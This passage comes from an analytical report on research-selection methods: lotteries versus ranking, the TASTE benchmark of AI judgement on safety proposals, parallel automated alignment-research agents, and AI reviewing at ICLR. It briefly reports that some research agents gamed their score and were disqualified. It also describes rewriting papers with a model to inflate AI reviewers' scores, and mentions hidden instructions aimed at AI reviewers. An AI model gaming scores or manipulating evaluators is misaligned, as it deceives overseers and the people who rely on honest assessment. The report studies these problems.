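This is good evidence against the claim that a draw among rejected papers does as well as reviewers' scores on average, but much weaker evidence about rare successes, because citation percentiles compress the differences between those successes and other papers. In the ICML data, half of the papers had at least 4 citations, a quarter had at least 11, and the most cited had 979. Moving from 4 citations to 11 raises a paper by about 25 percentile points, and moving from 11 to 979 raises it by at most another 25.

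If a rule selected 686 papers and found five extra ones like the last, it would raise the average by less than half a point, even if those five replaced papers at the 50th percentile. The test would not detect a gain that small. Wang acknowledges that "a null on the mean is not a null on the tail." A more direct test would count how many of the most-cited rejected papers each rule selects, but there are so few of these papers that the result would be uncertain.

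The draw would select few of the great papers among the rejections, because 686 places for 10,625 papers give each paper about a 6.5 percent chance. If there were ten great papers, it would most likely select one or none. Ranking by panel mean would do worse only if it placed great papers below typical rejected ones.

Citations are also a poor measure of the value of safety research. A result that stops one laboratory from relying on a flawed safety test could matter a great deal but attract few citations. Reviewers and the researchers who later cite papers largely belong to the same community. If both prefer fashionable topics, review scores will predict citations without necessarily predicting value.

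Huang found some signs of this. Reviewers had given papers on text-to-video generation high scores relative to the papers' later disruptiveness. By the same comparison, they had given somewhat low scores to papers on safe reinforcement learning, which studies how systems can learn by trial and error without taking dangerous actions. The doubts about the disruptiveness measure apply here too.

### Missing papers and papers near the line

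Wang could find citation records for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers. Coverage was about 97 percent up to 2021 but between 55 and 61 percent from 2022 on. The ranking of the rules stayed the same under three assumptions about the missing papers, including that none had any citations. Without any assumptions, minority support could have been anywhere from 31 points worse than the draw to 30 points better.

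Such extremes are unlikely. Minority support would beat the draw by 5 points only if the missing papers it selected averaged 18 percentile points above a typical rejected paper. It is hard to believe that papers nobody can find would rank that high.

The missing cases matter more for grants because, as Fang and Casadevall point out, the work in a rejected proposal often never happens. Reviewers of proposals also have to guess whether the work will succeed, while ICLR's reviewers were judging finished research. Proposal scores may therefore predict less, in which case the disadvantage of a random draw compared with ranking might be smaller.

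The test also puts the draw at a greater disadvantage than most funders would. It draws from all rejected papers, including those that every reviewer disliked, while the Swiss foundation draws only among proposals near its funding line. Filling the 1 percent budget's roughly 70 places by panel mean gained 10.7 points. Drawing the same number at random from the 686 papers with the highest panel means would have gained about 6.6 points on average, by a rough estimate from the table.

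The narrower draw would have kept more than half of the benefit of ranking, and may have kept all of it. The 95 percent interval for the 10.7 figure runs from 2.7 to 16.0, so we can't tell from the data whether reviewers' scores were still informative among the papers closest to acceptance.

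## TASTE: how well AI models judge safety research proposals

The TASTE benchmark, released in August 2026, relies on the judgement of experienced safety researchers instead of citations. It shows an AI model two proposals and checks whether the model picks the one a researcher preferred.

### How the benchmark works

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out what question might have led to each proposal. They then added questions of their own and kept 45 overall. One of these questions was what research would help when a system's defences pass every test but fail against new attacks in real use. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of under 300 words each.

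Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers judged the three proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs. The pairs discussed their disagreements, and each researcher could then revise their scores. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Reading and discussion took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

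The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Many of the 166 qualifying pairs involved the same few proposals, so Baig and colleagues allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

### How often the researchers agreed

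Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Random choices would agree half the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% |

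The first four rows compare proposals written for the same question. Discussion seems to have increased agreement between researchers only when they were strongly confident, and even then the rise from 59 to 68 percent could be luck, since each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons. After discussion, researchers were strongly confident in less than a fifth of their preferences, and the rest matched other researchers' preferences no more often than chance.

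This result is discouraging, but the three proposals for each question had passed the same selection process and were probably similar in quality. Real applications vary more in quality, so researchers would probably agree about them more often.

The 77 percent is also approximate. Most of the final pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, they put agreement at 83 percent. It falls to about 70 percent without the four most common proposals.

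### Why the researchers disagreed

The experiments with human panels could not separate mistakes from differences in standards or beliefs. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different beliefs, for example about how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
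| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear writing or ignorance of earlier work. An AI model could help with these without choosing any proposals, for example by pointing out a relevant paper.

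Different beliefs and weightings account for another 44 percent and are harder to resolve. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project that would check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. A funder that relies on a single evaluator takes one side in many such disagreements.

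### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, followed by Kimi K3 with 59 percent and Grok 4.5 with 58. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41 percent, and the average was 52.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent. Only Fable 5 scored above that range, and only narrowly. Its score is still weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60 percent on average. It is more encouraging that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when allowed to reason for longer, and that it reached 69 percent on pairs written for different questions when it could see those questions.

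Models with more general ability were not much better at judging proposals. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at long practical tasks, but scored 51 and 48 percent on TASTE.

Nobody appears to have published TASTE scores for models released since. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, considers the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. We can't infer from this whether Mythos 5.2 is also better at judging proposals.

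In the public discussion of the benchmark, one commenter objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers, while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter thought the test limited both sides too much, since researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly, without web search. A funder could give its evaluator more time and access to the literature, so the scores may understate what a careful setup could achieve.

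AI judges have done better in a larger study of computer science ideas. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons from 105 researchers, and 14 AI judges agreed with 60 to 73 percent of those comparisons on overall quality. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65 percent on *Ideation Arena* and 54 percent on TASTE. One likely reason is that the ideas in *Ideation Arena* came from AI systems of very different ability, and the weakest often produced short, vague proposals that were easy to spot.

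The researchers in that study agreed with each other only 57 percent of the time, less often than the best AI judge agreed with them. This can happen if each researcher's choices are noisy and the model has learned what most researchers prefer. A model can therefore predict experts' average preference even when the experts often disagree.

### Order effects and attention to the question

Some models' answers depended on which proposal came first. Swapping the order changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal by 25 percentage points on average, but asking again in the same order changed it by 16 points, so much of that change was run-to-run noise. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points. The benchmark averages each model's answers over both orders, and a funder that uses pairwise comparisons should do the same.

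Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Researchers and models were both told to ignore this, because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. When two proposals shared a question, 42 percent of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31 percent of the same-question pairs when it could see the question. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

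A grant call resembles such a question. An evaluator with this bias would favour applicants who repeat the call's wording and mark down those who think the funder is asking for the wrong thing. A funder could check for the bias by having the evaluator score the same proposals with and without the text of the call.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgments of importance, which were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Their judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better, but carried almost no weight in the models' overall preferences. Asking a model about each quality separately may therefore be more useful than asking which proposal is better.

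### What a coin toss would cost

On the benchmark's pairs, replacing a judge that is right 60 percent of the time with a coin toss means 10 fewer correct choices in every 100. Replacing one that is right 77 percent of the time means 27 fewer.

The value lost by randomizing also depends on how far apart the two proposals are. Suppose they differ in value by *d*, and a judge picks the better one with probability *p*. Compared with always funding the worse proposal, following the judge gains *pd* on average and tossing a coin gains *d*/2, so the coin toss loses an average of (*p* − ½) × *d* relative to the judge.

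Both *p* and *d* are likely to be smaller near a funding line, because Baig and colleagues chose pairs that were clear-cut. Their figures imply that researchers agreed only about 61 percent of the time on pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored one point apart. Baig and colleagues don't report model accuracy for such pairs. If Fable 5's advantage over a coin toss shrank in proportion to the researchers', its accuracy would be about 54 percent.

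| Pair and judge | Accuracy | Correct choices lost per 100 | Average loss in score points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points apart, researcher | 77% | 27 | 0.54 |
| Two points apart, Fable 5 | 60% | 10 | 0.20 |
| One point apart, researcher | 61% | 11 | 0.11 |
| One point apart, Fable 5 (assumed) | 54% | 4 | 0.04 |

For either judge, the loss from using a coin toss instead is about a fifth as large on the closer pair. The losses in the last column are probably too high because they rely on one researcher's scores, and other researchers would on average see a smaller difference between the proposals.

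*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) also suggests that close pairs are harder to judge. Three graduate students compared a trained model's proposals with proposals based on published papers, and the two kinds won equally often overall. The students were unanimous on only 5 to 12 percent of these pairs, compared with 27 to 32 percent when the trained model's proposals were paired with weaker ones.

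The discount applies only to close calls, so it doesn't carry over to a lottery among all applications.

### Use chance, or find a better judge?

These figures suggest that a funder with a weak AI judge would lose little by using chance, because the judge's preferences contain little information, but the funder still needs some other reason to hold a draw.

The other conclusion is that the funder should have people judge the proposals or improve the model. On the benchmark's pairs, replacing Fable 5 with a researcher would add 17 correct choices in every 100, while replacing it with a coin toss would lose 10. At ten minutes per proposal, two researchers could read and discuss 800 short proposals in about 270 hours of work between them. Full applications would take longer, but a funder that awards millions of pounds could probably afford the researchers' time.

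People would help less with the other pairs. The 77 percent figure applies only where a researcher was strongly confident and saw a large difference between the proposals, and most preferences in the study did not meet both conditions. Having people judge the remaining pairs might mostly replace the model's taste with someone else's. A funder could follow confident human judgements where they exist and hold a draw among the proposals that nobody feels strongly about. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower fields, which might leave fewer proposals for the draw.

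Human selection meetings have limits too. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

Improving the model may be cheaper than hiring more readers. Opus 5 scored 51 percent when predicting a particular researcher's preference and 62 percent when giving its own judgement. Kimi K3 improved from 59 to 66 percent after seeing examples of the researchers' scores and comments. These gains are roughly as large as Fable 5's advantage over a coin toss, although with so few pairs, some of the gains may be luck. The same changes made other models worse, so a funder would have to test them on its own evaluator.

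### Shared taste and research value

A high score on TASTE would show that a model shares the researchers' taste, but not that it knows which research is valuable. The ten researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and one of them supplied about 40 percent of the benchmark's right answers. Agreement from other researchers shows that these preferences are not just personal quirks, but the whole group could still share a blind spot.

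The proposals are also fairly conventional. During selection, Baig and colleagues favoured those that resembled existing fellowship proposals because they found that this improved quality, though they acknowledge that it reduced novelty. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognise a good idea unlike anything already in the field.

Training evaluators on such preferences could narrow what gets funded. Models given examples of the researchers' judgements often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A funder using such a model would favour those techniques even in proposals where they made little sense. If several funders used it, the preferences of ten people could influence much of the field.

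Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to evaluate training methods and keeping its pairs out of the training data. That prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers who keep the highest-scoring methods would still push their models towards the same taste. One commenter worried that Anthropic would use the benchmark to improve its models' research taste in general, which could speed up AI development as well as safety work. One of the benchmark's creators replied that skill at one task of this kind may not transfer well to others, and that the main contribution was a better way to collect human judgements.

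Models trained on human preferences need not all share one taste. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate model on each researcher's ratings, including those of two PhD researchers who each rated 2,000 ideas. A funder could do the same with researchers who hold opposing views and let each model choose some of the proposals to fund. This would preserve known disagreements more reliably than a random draw, which could favour the same side several times in a row. It would not help with ideas that all the researchers undervalue.

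### Predicting results that can be measured

Some studies avoid the problem of taste by asking models to predict experimental results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a system can tell which of two research ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. The system was right 63.6 percent of the time on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had tried, though the small sample makes this figure uncertain. The result is only slightly better than Fable 5's score on TASTE, but here the right answers came from experiments.

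AI models predict the results of experiments better when they have knowledge from earlier ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 experimental records to test whether models can predict which changes to an AI system will work. With knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27. When AI agents used these predictions to choose which experiments to run, the best improvement they found was 15.8 percent larger, or 11.6 percent larger when the knowledge came from other settings. A funder that recorded the results of its past grants might be able to improve its evaluator in a similar way, although many alignment projects have no comparable measure of success.

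AI models may already choose experiments better than human experts do when the problem is fixed and the goal is measurable. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

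However, the models were given the problem and could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Selecting proposals requires judging which problems matter, usually before any results exist. *rTaste* (2026) is closer to this situation. It had AI agents read a new paper, propose five inexpensive experiments and choose among them. It found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written first. In this case, using a different selection rule would not have sacrificed any measurable benefit from the agent's own choice.

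*TastyBench* found that models also did badly at predicting how quickly papers collect citations, but it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of research taste.

Choosing at random among unusual AI-written proposals may not uncover many neglected opportunities either. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published. The models often identified the same broad topics as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that most of those ideas were weaker, though experts who share a blind spot would also give a good unfamiliar idea a low rating.

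If models judge measurable work more accurately than other work, replacing their judgments with chance will do more harm for some proposals than for others in the same grant call. Tossing a coin between two ways of improving a known safety test could waste useful predictions, but tossing one between two theories of how advanced AI might deceive its overseers might waste very little. A funder could use the model to rank the measurable projects and reserve separate places for the others, filled by human review or a draw. That would also keep measurable projects from being favoured just because the model can predict their results.

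## Nine automated alignment researchers: assigned directions against free choice

An AI agent that does research repeatedly chooses among its own ideas, whereas a grant funder chooses among other people's. Wen and colleagues had nine such agents work on one alignment problem in parallel, and compared agents that chose their own approach with agents that each received a different starting direction.

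The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable AI model using only the labels of a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The task was to tell which of two chat replies people prefer. The strong model had about four billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion. If the strong model just learns to reproduce the weak model's labels, it also reproduces the mistakes in them.

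### How the score works

The agents tried to raise a number called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75.

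Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents. They worked many more hours than two people can in a week, and they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many tries on the same test data. Some agents gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

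### Two teams of nine

Each agent ran its own experiments, posted its findings to a shared forum and could download the other agents' code. Agents in the undirected team chose what to try, while each agent in the directed team started with a different research direction. Clark's *Import AI 454* quotes the researchers' description of these directions as "very ambiguous and short". One was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out what a model already knows without using labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another agent started with using tools that examine a model's internal workings, and another with giving some training examples more weight than others.

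The directed team improved faster and finished higher, at 0.97. Anthropic reports that the undirected team reached almost three times the human baseline, or slightly below 0.69. The undirected team therefore achieved most of the directed team's improvement over the human baseline, and assigning directions added roughly another 0.3.

The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This may be because all nine were copies of one model and probably had the same tendencies, or because they read the same forum, where one agent's success could attract the others. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

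Other work suggests that shared habits would be enough to reduce variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI-generated product ideas were much less varied when each came from a separate session than when one session produced several, even though the separate sessions could not influence each other. Presumably a model that writes several ideas in one session can see what it has already suggested. The ordinary randomness in a model's output is therefore a poor source of variety. Giving the model different personas and constraints made its ideas more varied.

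Mixing models may not help much either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured the distance between research ideas in the same area. The average distance was 0.554 for AI-generated ideas and 0.599 for papers by human researchers. It was 0.570 between ideas from different AI models, only about a third of the way from the AI average to the human one.

### Measuring variety with entropy

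To track convergence, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering or curriculum (the order in which a model sees its training examples). At each point in the run, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over the families:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working in a given family, and the sum runs over all the families in use. If seven agents work in one family and two in another, the shares are 7/9 and 2/9. The two terms are 0.28 and 0.48, and they add up to 0.76 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

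| How nine agents divide | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal families |
|---|---|---|
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |
| Seven and two | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Three, three and three | 1.58 | 3 |
| Each in a different family | 3.17 | 9 |

The undirected team's entropy fell quickly, while the directed team's stayed high. The directed team's entropy unsurprisingly started high, since the researchers had given its agents different directions. It is more informative that these agents kept working in different directions for so long, although they could read about each other's successes and were free to change course.

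Entropy is a crude measure of research diversity. It counts two very different kinds of self-training as the same, depends on how Claude sorts the ideas, and doesn't measure their quality. Its maximum also falls as agents finish, to 2.32 bits when five are left, so a late decline doesn't necessarily mean that the remaining agents are converging.

### Dealing out directions or drawing them

The undirected team shows that research can narrow quickly when one model makes all the choices, which is the main worry behind proposals to add randomness. The remedy in this experiment was for people to write the directions and give each agent a different one. No team drew its directions at random.

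Assigning each agent a different direction covers a field better than having agents draw directions independently. If nine agents each drew one of eleven families at random, they would cover about 6.3 families on average, with an entropy of about 2.5 bits. Assigning them nine different families guarantees coverage of all nine, with an entropy of 3.17 bits. Which agent gets which direction matters little, because the agents are copies of each other.

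Random selection would matter if there were more directions than agents. With 40 possible directions and nine agents, for example, someone would have to pick nine by judgement, by a model's ranking or by a random draw. Wen and colleagues did not compare these methods. An operator who assigns directions still depends on whoever writes the list, which won't include directions that nobody thought of.

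The experiment also can't show that variety itself caused the higher score. The directions came from researchers who knew the field, so they may have worked partly as hints about what was promising. To test this, one could add a team with nine directions drawn at random from a long list, and another in which all nine agents start from the same good direction.

There was also only one team of each kind. The agents shared their findings, so one lucky discovery could improve a whole team's results, and the nine agents are not nine independent tests. The published uncertainty bands for entropy come from resampling the agents within a team, so they don't show how much the result would change with a new team.

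### Ideas written in advance

Wen and colleagues describe informal findings from several other arrangements they tried during development, but they did not confirm these findings at full scale.

In one arrangement, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the research began, which led to much worse results than vague directions did. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many of the ideas also sounded well founded but failed in practice. Agents that had committed to them kept using computing time on them, which they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

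A lottery would tend to reproduce any imbalance in the pool of ideas. If 60 of 100 ideas involve self-training, nine random picks will include an average of 5.4 of them. Drawing a family of ideas first and then an idea within it would spread the picks more evenly, but someone would have to define the families.

The researchers also considered evolutionary search, which repeatedly picks ideas by score and modifies them. It can keep a search varied by giving extra weight to directions that few agents have explored, even if their scores are low. Wen and colleagues still prefer to let the model decide what to try next, because evolutionary search uses only the final score. If an idea scores badly because a poor setting made training unstable, evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can correct the setting and try again.

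This is a reasonable objection to any rule that ignores why something failed, including a lottery. But Wen and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, and the model they would trust with the decision is the same one that converged on self-training when it had no assigned direction. Their directed team was a compromise in which people set the starting points and the model made every later decision. Prescribing more seems to have hurt performance, since agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one.

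### Taste or diversity

A common objection to automated research is that AI models lack research taste, the ability to sense which ideas will work. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". For example, simpler methods may do better than estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct, even though that idea sounds elegant. Anthropic similarly suggests that enough ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

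An example shows when this could be true. Suppose each method family independently has a 10 percent chance of containing an excellent method, and one agent is enough to find it. Nine agents in nine families then have a 61 percent chance of finding at least one. If all nine work in the same two families, the chance is 19 percent, so spreading them out helps even when nobody knows in advance which family is best.

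But the team must still recognise the excellent method when it finds it. Here a server returned a score for every attempt, and an hour of an agent's work cost about $22. Most alignment research has no such score, and without one even the best model on TASTE did little better than chance. A grant funder also can't pay for every idea and keep the best, because each one may take a year. Diversity can't replace taste in this way when an idea takes a lot of time or money to try, or when its result is hard to judge. Anthropic accepts part of this point. It says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and it expects evaluation to become the bottleneck once ideas are easy to generate.

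### The result at production scale

A method that scores well may not work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The best version improved the model by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's knowledge was too simple, and they tested only this one method.

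The agents' methods had mixed results on other tasks. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked with.

That matters for the argument from diversity because a team that tries many different methods and keeps the highest-scoring one has more chances of finding an excellent method, but also more chances of finding one that only suits the test. Wen and colleagues report no transfer tests for the undirected team's methods, so the directed team's lead might shrink or grow in a new setting.

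### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents a wider range of problems. Teams of five agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open-weight models for about 30 minutes per method. A method's score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

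The agents made progress on all ten failures, but their methods converged even more strongly than in the first experiment. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a published technique. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If such a technique had a hidden flaw, nearly all of a team's results would share it. Yet scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly, and Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

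One part of the study comes close to testing a lottery. For jailbreaks, the researchers had collected seven ideas from human experts, and they ran three kinds of team seven times each:

- teams that received no human idea
- teams in which all five agents started from the same human idea
- teams in which each agent started from a different human idea, with the five drawn at random from the seven

The teams with five different ideas started out more varied than those with one, at 1.9 bits against 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when 10 of the last 11 methods belong to one family. The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, although the differences were within the margin of error.

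A random start therefore added some variety, but only briefly and with no visible benefit. The agents were told to try their assigned idea faithfully first, and could then drop it if something else clearly worked better. To keep a search broad, an operator would probably have to renew the assignments during the run or restrict what the agents may switch to. The experiment doesn't show whether drawing ideas at random is better or worse than picking the top-ranked ones, because no team received the five that experts or a model considered best. The draws also differed little, since any two sets of five ideas from seven share at least three.

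It is not clear why different starting points helped in the first experiment but not in the follow-up. One possible reason is that the first used vague directions and the follow-up used detailed proposals. Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas worked less well. Jailbreaks are also a well-studied problem, and the agents began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may have converged on a good method. The difference may also be due to luck. The follow-up ran seven teams of each kind and the first experiment only one, so the follow-up's result is more reliable, at least for problems with an established literature.

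Chen and colleagues find one sign in favour of exploration. On average, teams reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run, which the researchers call the exploratory phase. But variety was only slightly higher in that quarter than later, and early gains are the easiest to find in almost any search.

Two extra runs forced the agents to be original by letting them train a model only if another AI model rated the proposed method as sufficiently surprising. The filter raised the score on sycophancy and made no difference on power seeking. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the resulting model was much safer than the ordinary run's on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. One run for each failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a team can avoid the obvious methods without randomizing and without lowering its score much.

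Studies of other research agents mostly find that variety helps. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to reduce a small language model's prediction error from a starting value of 1.0810. After 200 trials, ten agents with assigned specialisms had reached 1.0731, ten without specialisms 1.0745, and a single agent 1.0754. A run without the shared record of earlier trials reached only 1.0774, so the record seems to have mattered more than the specialisms. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

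*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* reports that more diverse ideas improve agents' results on a set of machine-learning tasks. *FML-bench* (2025) finds the same tendency when it compares agent designs running on one model. When it compares models within one design, diversity is no longer decisive, and skills such as reasoning and coding also matter.

For problems with a measurable outcome, directly comparing assigned, drawn and freely chosen directions would be affordable. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at roughly $4 an hour, excluding training hardware. At that rate, a team of five working for 48 hours would cost about $960, and ten teams of each of the three kinds would cost less than $30,000.

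## AI screening in use at conferences, funders and journals

Conferences and funders already let AI influence selection, mostly without controlled comparisons of that kind. At conferences, this happened largely because reviewers had language models write their reviews. Funders have introduced AI more deliberately, as a first filter or a second opinion.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models for its 2026 conference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers, using labels from a detector that classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. The conference had not planned this share, and whether a paper got an AI review depended on who happened to review it. Senior committee members still made the final decisions.

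Baumann and colleagues tested whether human or AI review scores better predicted acceptance, using the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

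The comparison favours the human scores because committee members used them to make the decisions being predicted, and may have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated. Each paper also had about four reviews, most of them human, so the human average was probably less noisy.

Baumann and colleagues also generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation between AI scores is not unusual, since the variances that Cortes and Lawrence calculated for NeurIPS 2014 imply a correlation of about 0.46 between two human reviewers. The low correlation with human scores is more worrying. If both figures are right, averaging any number of such AI reviews would raise it only to about 0.21, because averaging does not remove the ways in which AI scores consistently differ from human scores. The 0.49 and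 0.15 figures are rough because they come from only 60 papers.

The AI reviewers also gave higher scores than people did. GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The average paper would therefore pass a threshold of 6 if either model scored it, even though that threshold was demanding when people did the scoring.

### Rewriting papers to raise AI scores

Authors can raise these scores cheaply. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the result, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model.

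The rewrites mostly changed the style, adding cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the substantive additions were interpretations that the experiments did not support. Most conferences ban hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, but no conference rule forbids such a rewrite, so organisers can't treat the two alike.

The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rising by 6.5 percent. Only the writing had changed, so the increase doesn't show that the ideas became more uniform. However, an evaluator that rewards one style could discourage authors from presenting unusual work in an unusual way.

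How much a rewrite helps depends on the selection rule. If an AI model does all the scoring, a 0.45-point gain can lift a paper from just below the cutoff to above it under top-k selection. Under a Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 2, the same gain raises the paper's chance of selection by at most 10 percentage points. If only one of the paper's four reviewers is an AI model, its average score rises by 0.11 points, and its chance in the lottery by at most 2.5 percentage points. Adding human reviewers therefore reduces the reward for gaming even without a lottery.

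### Whether reviewers still find different problems

Two reviews can sound alike without making the same points, so Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had an AI model list the separate problems that each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If two reviewers each raise eight problems and have one in common, the overlap is 12.5 percent.

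At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviewers raised about as many problems as before, and a third review still added 5.46 new ones, about a tenth fewer than the 6.12 it added a year earlier.

AI probably accounts for part of the increase. In 2026 and 2027, the overlap between two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited was 4.5 percentage points higher than between two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some unflagged reviews may contain AI text that the detector missed. Gusev does not claim that AI caused the change.

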